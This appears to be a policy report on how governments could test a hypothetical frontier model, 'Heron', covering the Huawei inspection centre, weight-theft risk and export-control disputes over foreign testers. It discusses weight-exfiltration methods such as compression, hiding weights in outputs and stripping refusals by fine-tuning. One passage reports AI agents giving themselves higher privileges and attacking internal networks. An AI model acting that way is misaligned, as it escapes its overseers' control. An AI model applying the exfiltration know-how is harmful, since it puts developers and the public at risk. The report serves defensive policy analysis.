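The Huawei centre is the best evidence that code inspection can work. Its engineers found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018. They generally reported these to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so operators could protect their networks while they waited for a repair. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called that year's report the most detailed public account by any national government of security problems in Huawei's products. The NCSC saw the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working.

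The public verdicts were less reliable. In 2016 the board advised that risks were sufficiently mitigated, although the centre still had only part of the source code and no proof that it matched the binaries in use. The 2016 report described early work on proving that match, known as binary equivalence, as promising. A reader could easily have concluded that the engineers had checked the software Britain was running.

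Companies can also claim more than the inspectors found. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report attested that the company's equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways in) (Huawei, 2019). The board had made the narrower statement that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had found resulted from Chinese state interference. The engineers could not have ruled out a backdoor without linking the source code to the binaries, and even then a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a careless mistake.

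The centre did not inspect equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, so its findings do not show whether Huawei's code was worse than its competitors'.

### What carries over to AI models

A centre that examined Heron could not use binary equivalence to check how the company had trained it. Repeating the training, unlike recompiling a program, would take too much computation. Even if the centre did repeat it, the new weights would probably not match the originals, because thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different orders and the rounding differences accumulate over a training run.

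In another respect, AI models are easier to check than compiled software. The weights aren't compiled, so the centre can examine the same file that the company runs and identify it by its digital fingerprint, although it still has to confirm which file customers are using. Heron's filters and the programs that connect it to customers are ordinary software, so the centre could demand repeatable builds for them, as the NCSC did.

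Reading a model's weights is much less informative than reading code. An engineer reading code can see that a function doesn't check the size of its input, and can count how often programmers used that function. No single number in Heron's weights shows that the model will help with a pathogen, so the centre would have to rely mainly on testing the model.

The Huawei centre's staffing rules would transfer more easily to AI. GCHQ led the choice of the centre's managers, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may interview. The British example suggests that a company can pay its reviewers without controlling their conclusions. But the managing director's power over money, hiring and purchasing still depended on a letter from Huawei, which expired in December 2020 before the company had issued a new one.

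Published verdicts would also be useful, provided the reviewers stated what they could not check. From 2018 the Oversight Board did this well, explaining publicly why it could offer only limited assurance. Its members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed the reports unanimously. In a verdict on Heron, the reviewers should say just as plainly if they had no access to a helpful-only version or to the complete test logs.

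The centre's ability to follow up over several years, which a team visiting for a few weeks would lack, may be its most valuable feature to copy. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on flaws in Huawei's build process, and the company rejected it. Two years later the same engineers helped show that the flaws were real and affected products across the company.

The timetable would have to change, however. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least every two years, but Heron's developer may have replaced it several times by then. The reviewers would need to examine each new model as well, and check whether a fault they found in Heron's tests had reappeared in its successor's tests.

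## How dangerous is it for a government to hold a copy of frontier weights?

The Huawei centre needed the company's source code to do its work. An agency that wanted to test Heron on its own machines would need the weights, which are more dangerous to lose. Anyone who stole them would have a working model, while a thief with source code still has to find a flaw in it and a network to attack.

### What a thief gets

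*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, explains that a model's weights combine the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into it. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

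Someone who steals the weights also bypasses the safeguards. Heron's filters run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals, as it did with gpt-oss. The company can't see what the thief asks the model or cut off their access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Nobody can recall copies once they are circulating.

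However, a stolen model loses value as other models catch up. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If a free model matches Heron within a year, the theft brings the danger forward by at most a year. That could still be enough time to do serious harm, especially if the stolen copy is the helpful-only version that a reviewer asked for.

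### How quickly the weights could leave

Suppose Heron has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore give defenders about three months to notice a theft, rather than about two hours. Anthropic said in May 2025 that, for this reason, it had begun to restrict the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights.

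The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers. If Heron holds a million conversations a day and writes 4,000 bytes in each, it sends out 4 gigabytes a day, which takes less than half a megabit a second. A testing agency can guard its copy more tightly than the company can in this respect, because it needs to send out far less. If it runs 10,000 conversations a day, it can limit outgoing data to 40 megabytes a day, and at that rate sending out a terabyte would take about 68 years.

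Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A thief can weaken the limits by compressing the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft significantly shortens the time needed. If a thief could shrink Heron to one-sixteenth of its size, the 93 days would fall to about six.

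A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs to make this kind of theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. But none of these measures stops someone from copying the file onto a drive and leaving with it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

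| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example of a measure RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restricting and logging access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeping track of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
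| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storing the weights on a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

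Developers don't publish ratings on this scale. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. That fits Anthropic's description of the security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which aimed to stop criminal groups but not state hackers or sophisticated insiders.

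*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top security level into detailed requirements. Companies may be slow to adopt them. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development.

Governments don't publish ratings either, and different agencies would probably score very differently. SL5 calls for the same level of protection as top-secret intelligence. An agency that handles such material already has part of what it needs, but a regulator with an ordinary office network does not.

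### What a second copy adds

As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals Heron from the company and a 3% chance that someone steals it from the agency. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe for a year is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 7.85%, more than 1.5 times the chance with the company's copy alone. Over five years, the second copy raises the chance of at least one theft from about 23% to about 34%.

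The result depends heavily on the agency's security. If the agency's yearly risk is 10%, the combined risk is 14.5%, nearly three times the company's own.

The risks may not be independent, because the same attacker may go after both copies. Suppose the only serious threat is one foreign state, which tries to steal Heron in one year out of ten. When it tries, it has a 50% chance of succeeding at the company and a 30% chance at the agency. The separate yearly risks are still 5% and 3%. But in a year when the state tries, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%, so the yearly average is 6.5%. The second copy adds less risk than before because the state would sometimes have stolen the company's copy anyway.

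Holding copies of the weights could also attract more attacks on an agency. An agency that held models from five companies could lose all five in one break-in, so a foreign state would have more reason to attack it. If attacks did increase, an estimate of the risk of a break-in made before the models arrived would be too low.

### How governments have lost secrets

Three American losses are especially useful for judging the agency's risk.

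In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. In spring 2014 the office had watched one intruder in its network and then expelled him, but it missed a second who had used a contractor's login. It found the second almost a year later.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has explained publicly how the tools got out. Other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which cost its victims an estimated $10 billion or more. Microsoft had already released a patch that protected anyone who installed it from that tool, but there is no equivalent patch for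 a stolen model.

In the third loss, known as Vault 7, a CIA engineer named Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing documents about them in March 2017. A CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 34 times the size of Heron. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA didn't discover the theft until WikiLeaks published the documents. According to the review, the agency might still not have known about it if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet.

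More recent breaches mostly involved unclassified systems. In December 2024 the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had reached its employees' computers with a key stolen from a software supplier. In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that had tested Claude for nuclear knowledge. There was no public sign that they reached classified information. The following month, the federal courts acknowledged persistent attacks on their case-filing system, which also holds sealed documents.

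A yearly risk of 3% therefore looks optimistic for an agency with ordinary civilian networks. The record of intelligence agencies is harder to interpret, because the public learns about a few of their failures and almost never about the secrets they have kept. The assumption that breaches at agencies and companies are independent also looks weak, since both buy software from the same suppliers. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from one supplier, SolarWinds, and used it to get into several federal departments and Microsoft.

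### How developers have lost theirs

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence against theft than it sounds, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted it online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both companies had deliberately given the weights to outsiders. Neither had guarded its model as a national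 secret, but these leaks are the most direct evidence that extra copies are dangerous.

Other incidents suggest that the risk at companies themselves isn't small. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, although reportedly not into the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records that unauthorised users reached the restricted model through a contractor. That is less serious than stealing the weights, because Anthropic could revoke the users' access.

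Some of the attackers have been AI models. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, OpenAI's own agents gave themselves higher privileges in software that the company hosted and attacked its internal networks more than once. METR and Redwood Research did not evaluate that attack because the records they received did not cover that period. An agency that ran Heron would have to guard against the model as well as thieves, and would probably know less about how the model behaves than the developer does.

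### Would some agencies guard Heron better?

Supporters of government custody can argue that some agencies are much better than any company at keeping secrets. Intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies vet their staff, keep their most sensitive work on isolated networks and have long experience catching spies. A developer, by contrast, has to connect its model to the internet to sell it.

Government facilities can also run frontier models on classified networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. Scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*. They use the model for research, not to check a safety case.

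The argument is persuasive for a few agencies, despite Vault 7. But it doesn't justify a second copy, because the company keeps the first. Even if the agency's yearly risk were only 0.5%, adding its copy would raise the combined risk from the company's 5% to about 5.5%. Better security at the agency would reduce the total only if the agency held the weights instead of the company, or taught the company to guard them. The second option seems more useful, since it protects the copy most likely to leak.

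Most safety reviewers also don't work for agencies of this kind. The US centre that tests models by agreement has a small budget, so it would probably have to borrow a secure site from an agency with other interests.

### When the tester wants to use the model

An agency could keep Heron secure from theft and still misuse it. The NSA is the clearest example because it protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both.

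Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then give the government early access to these models. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for offensive hacking.

The NSA already appears to use frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report suggests that the agency would find such a model useful, but it isn't evidence of misuse, because nothing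 in either article suggests that the NSA got Mythos through a safety test.

Testing a model's cyber abilities can be hard to separate from using them. Suppose the NSA asks Heron to look for flaws in a widely used operating system and Heron finds a serious one. The agency has learned something about Heron, but it also has a new way into millions of computers. It could warn the manufacturer or keep the flaw for its own operations. For more than five years, the NSA reportedly kept the flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited.

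If Heron runs on the company's servers, the company may be able to notice such use and object. With its own copy, the agency can use the model unobserved. The agency could also gain from a delay in Heron's release, because until then few others would have a model that could find the same flaws. A developer that suspected this might stop volunteering its models, and the agency would then learn less about their dangers.

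The NSA's double role also qualifies it to judge a model's hacking abilities. Britain accepted a similar arrangement for Huawei, in which GCHQ, which also spies abroad, oversaw the inspectors. Like those inspectors, the NSA could agree to tell the manufacturer promptly about any flaw it finds while testing a model. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse, with NSA involvement, to coordinate software repairs, but it doesn't require testers to report their findings to the clearinghouse.

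### Making a copy less dangerous

An agency that needs its own copy should keep it at an isolated site, with no outside connection and no personal devices. Isolation removes the easiest route for a thief, but staff still have to bring in test software and take out results. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes ways of reaching isolated networks, and a dishonest employee may already have access. Isolation is also inconvenient for research, since engineers can't download a missing tool or have the developer's staff look at a fault remotely.

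**Shorter loans** reduce the exposure. If the agency's 3% risk is spread evenly over the year, holding Heron for 30 days carries a risk of about 0.25%, and the combined risk falls from 7.85% to about 5.2%. But the risk may not be spread evenly, because an intruder already in the network, like the one the personnel office missed, could copy the file the day it arrives.

Deletion is also hard to verify, because the company can't prove that nobody made another copy. It could send the weights on encrypted drives and have its staff watch the agency destroy the drives, but this wouldn't reveal an earlier copy.

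Under **split custody**, running the model requires both the agency's file and a separate key. The company generates the key, a random string of bits as long as the weights. Wherever the key has a 1, the company flips the matching bit of the weights, and it gives the agency the result. Without the key, the agency's file is indistinguishable from random noise, so a thief who steals only that file can't recover the weights.

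The protection ends when the agency runs Heron, because the agency's computers then need the real weights. The company could send the string for each session, but then it could end a review by withholding the string. Specialised hardware might partly solve the problem of exposed weights by keeping them locked inside a device while the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* suggests such hardware could suit national security sites where today's secure enclaves aren't strong enough, but treats it as still to be developed.

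A watermark hidden in the agency's copy of the weights would help identify where a leak came from. Without one, the company and the agency could each blame the other. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines watermarks as a defence, along with making weights harder to compress. A watermark can't prevent a theft, and a thief may try to remove it.

A developer might struggle to recover its losses if a US agency leaked its weights. People generally can't sue the federal government unless Congress has allowed it, and the law that permits many negligence claims excludes officials' policy judgements. Victims of the Office of Personnel Management breach reached a $63 million settlement in 2022, but they relied on the Privacy Act, which protects people's records, not a company's weights. A developer would therefore need a contract that sets out compensation. Even then, taxpayers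 would bear the cost, so officials would have less reason to be careful than a company's owners would. Compensation also wouldn't undo an attack carried out with the stolen model.

### What the June order promises

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government's access to models that companies share voluntarily must be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could stop the NSA from using a model under test in its own operations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of access instead of 30.

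These terms are weaker than they look. The order doesn't specify whether access means queries or a copy of the weights, and it doesn't require the government to delete a copy after 30 days. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a company couldn't rely on the order alone in court. A legal note published by Mondaq points out that the order leaves the details, including safeguards for weights, to the agencies that carry it out.

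Those agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Companies that took part may know the terms, but outsiders can't tell whether those terms forbid operational use. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its test methods classified. It could also publish its rules on storing, using and deleting weights, since they needn't reveal anything about the tests.

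Until it does, Heron's developer should put those rules in a signed contract before it copies the file. The contract should name the site, the people who may use the model and what they may use it for. It should also require the agency to report a suspected theft immediately, because the developer may need to warn others before anyone uses the stolen copy.

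## Which country's regulators may see a model when governments disagree?

A contract between Heron's developer and an American agency doesn't help another government that wants to examine Heron. The leading Western developers are mostly American and sell their models worldwide, but the US government treats the strongest models as security assets. In 2026 it restricted foreigners' access to some of these models while officials in Brussels and London were trying to test them.

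### The June directive

The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected companies. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute was already testing it, while the European Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided a question about whether the Commission had requested access. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative, but Regnier could not yet say which EU body would receive that model or how that body would keep it secure.

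On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on public sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a limited group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no way to separate Americans from other users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

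Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the officials' letter gave no details. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

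### When looking counts as exporting

Under American rules, a company can export controlled technology or source code without sending it abroad. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", and letting the person read it can be enough. If such a control applied to Heron, its developer would need a licence before letting an official from the EU's AI Office read the training code in San Francisco.

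The rules are less clear for queries, because the user receives answers and not the model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the user received no controlled item. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this guidance widely cited. But the June order covered ordinary use of the models, and Greenberg Traurig warned that it could extend to requests that a company's software sends automatically. A British official who typed test questions into either model would have been a foreign national using it.

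Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, but a judge may see little left to decide now that the order has ended.

The United States has since dropped its general rule on exporting weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new rule, mainly about remote use of advanced chips, removed the control on weights from 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

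The bureau can still send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. Heron's developer could probably send the weights to Brussels today without a licence, but a letter could change that within hours, and a regulator can't easily plan a review around an unpublished rule.

### American testers first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only. This was the first time the UK institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee chairman and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to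 expand access.

The EU made some progress in the same month. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and had earlier received GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and Anthropic had already released its successor. ENISA also doesn't enforce the AI Act and got the model through negotiation, so its access doesn't show what the AI Office could obtain by legal demand.

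Two weeks later, Politico cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

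Public evidence doesn't establish that this request was why the UK institute didn't get Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it allowed companies to share a model once American testers had finished.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had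 never confirmed a wider loss of access. When a reporter asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Public confirmation of the reversal has therefore come from London, not Washington. Later, in December, the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, which is further evidence of the reversal.

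In November, Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission could open investigations after its requests for information, according to ECO. It isn't clear whether any EU body has received a model newer than Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The UK has no legal right to test models. It apparently lost access because of a White House request and regained it by lobbying. A developer that likewise refused access to the European Commission could be breaking EU law.

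### If the Commission demands what Washington forbids

If the Commission used its powers under the AI Act to demand Heron's weights and the Commerce Department then forbade their export, the developer would have several options, all of them risky.

| Choice | Risk in the United States | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weights without a licence | Prosecution, fines and a ban on exporting | None for refusing access |
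| Refuse | None | A fine, and possibly restrictions on selling Heron |
| Apply for a licence | None while the company waits | The Commission's deadline may pass first |
| Offer supervised access in California | The company may still need a licence for foreign reviewers | The Commission may consider the offer inadequate |
| Withdraw Heron from the EU | None | Lost sales, and possible fines for earlier violations |

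American law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each deliberate violation of export controls. Civil penalties don't require intent and can reach more than $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. The Commerce Department can also take away a company's right to export, which might cost a developer with customers worldwide more than any fine. The EU's fines are also serious, but its penalties don't include prison.

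A developer would do best to apply for a licence immediately and offer the Commission another kind of access while it waits, since weights are only one of the kinds the Commission can request. If the Commission wants to know whether Heron recognises tests, the developer could let it study the model's activations on the company's own servers. The Commission would have less reason to accept access through queries alone.

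The AI Act makes no exception for companies that can't comply because foreign law forbids it. But fines require intent or negligence, so a developer that had tried every lawful alternative would have a good argument for a small fine or none. Its argument would be much weaker if it had only followed an informal American request like the one in September, because a request doesn't make it illegal to comply with EU law.

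The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits this excuse. A foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data out of the EU. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China could view Europeans' data remotely. European regulators count remote viewing as a transfer, much as American officials can count it as an export.

American courts have also been reluctant to excuse companies from producing evidence because a foreign law forbids it. France's blocking statute makes it a crime to hand over commercial documents for foreign lawsuits unless the request goes through official channels. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American judges could still order French companies to produce evidence, although they should weigh the foreign country's interests.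 France has rarely prosecuted anyone under the statute. The threat of an American export prosecution is more credible, so a European court might give it more weight.

The EU adopted a blocking statute in 1996 to stop European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's top court held that judges enforcing the statute must consider whether complying with it would cause a company disproportionate losses. The statute covers only the foreign laws on its list, which doesn't include controls on AI models. If the EU added such controls, a developer's European subsidiary would have to break either the controls or the statute.

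Governments have had more success with agreements. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Congress ended the case in 2018 with a law that extended such warrants to data held abroad. The law also allows agreements that let each country's investigators request data directly from the other's companies, and one with the UK took effect in 2022. It covers only evidence of serious crime, so it gives nobody a right to test Heron, but a similar agreement could.

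### Who should go first?

The American case for getting access first is mainly about timing. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders most if they can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. Each additional tester also increases the risk of theft or leaks.

These are good reasons for a short delay but weaker ones for excluding the UK institute, which can do much of its work by querying the developer's servers. The US government would know less about American models without the institute's tests, such as those of Astra.

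Other governments bear much of the same risk. Heron could help a customer in Munich as easily as one in Chicago, and a stolen copy could be used against a hospital anywhere. Early access also helps governments protect themselves. NDTV Profit reports that two British government projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. But using a model for defence goes beyond checking a safety case, and a government could also use the model for spying. Foreigners have the same objection to the NSA's role in American testing.

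Developers mostly want to keep selling abroad without provoking another order like the one in June, and they have already adjusted their launches. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the government was now approving who could join the companies' restricted programmes. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls makes it voluntary in name only.

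That argument fits the companies' behaviour, though developers may also find the restrictions convenient. A company that would rather not show Heron to the Commission can say the US government forbids it. The Commission should therefore ask to see the order or the rejected licence application.

### Inspecting on the developer's home soil

Foreign regulators could examine Heron in the United States without moving the weights. American accounting inspectors did something similar in a long dispute with China. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States, but for years China would not let it see the working papers of auditors there. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board still could not inspect.

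The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine, read complete papers and interviewed staff. They could view some sensitive information but not take copies of it. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined at two large firms. Reviewing documents abroad evidently did not prevent the inspectors from finding problems, but it took a credible threat for them to gain access.

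The Commission can make a comparable threat, because it can fine a developer and restrict sales. However, moving the review to California doesn't by itself solve the problem of deemed exports, because under an order like the one in June, a French inspector could not use the model there either. The Commission could appoint American citizens as its experts, but they might need a licence to send detailed technical findings back to Brussels. A licence that named the foreign inspectors would be a better solution.

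### Relying on another country's review

Governments could also let one country test a model and share its results. This is the easiest arrangement for the US government to accept, because foreign officials would not get access to the model or its weights. Partners would need the test methods, the conditions and a good sample of the transcripts as well as the scores. They would also have to trust the tester to report unfavorable results about a company that the tester's own government regards as a national asset.

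Aviation has gone further through mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets agreed minimum standards. An agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, lets each side focus its review on selected parts of the other's designs.

After the second 737 MAX crash, the EU's aviation agency grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. It then carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Recognizing FAA certifications had saved years of duplicated work on other aircraft, but the EU agency still needed the power and expertise to check for itself when it no longer trusted the FAA's work.

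Mutual recognition would be premature for frontier models. Countries have no agreed minimum standard for a safety case, and the United States issues no certificate that the EU could recognise. Governments might begin by recognising one another's narrower tests. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products, but only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny. Governments could likewise accept a partner's routine tests of Heron and repeat the tests that the release decision depends on.

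**Joint testing** would let governments develop common methods first. In November 2024 the United States, the UK, the EU and seven other members launched a network of national AI safety institutes. In its first exercise, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could affect the score, which is useful to know before relying on a foreign result. But Meta had already published the model's weights, so the exercise did not show whether governments would share access to a restricted model.

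The American and British institutes offered better evidence in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, before its public release, OpenAI's o1. Those tests depended on the companies' consent and good relations between the two governments. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global standards for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, so a global agreement looks unlikely soon.

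A smaller agreement is more realistic. The Commerce Department could issue a standing licence to named testing bodies in allied countries, starting a fixed number of days after American testers receive a model. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the foreign testers would have to report serious software flaws promptly to the manufacturer and the US government. American testers would still go first, and allied testers would know when they could begin. The department could still revoke the licence, but it would have to withdraw a published commitment instead of making a private request to a company.
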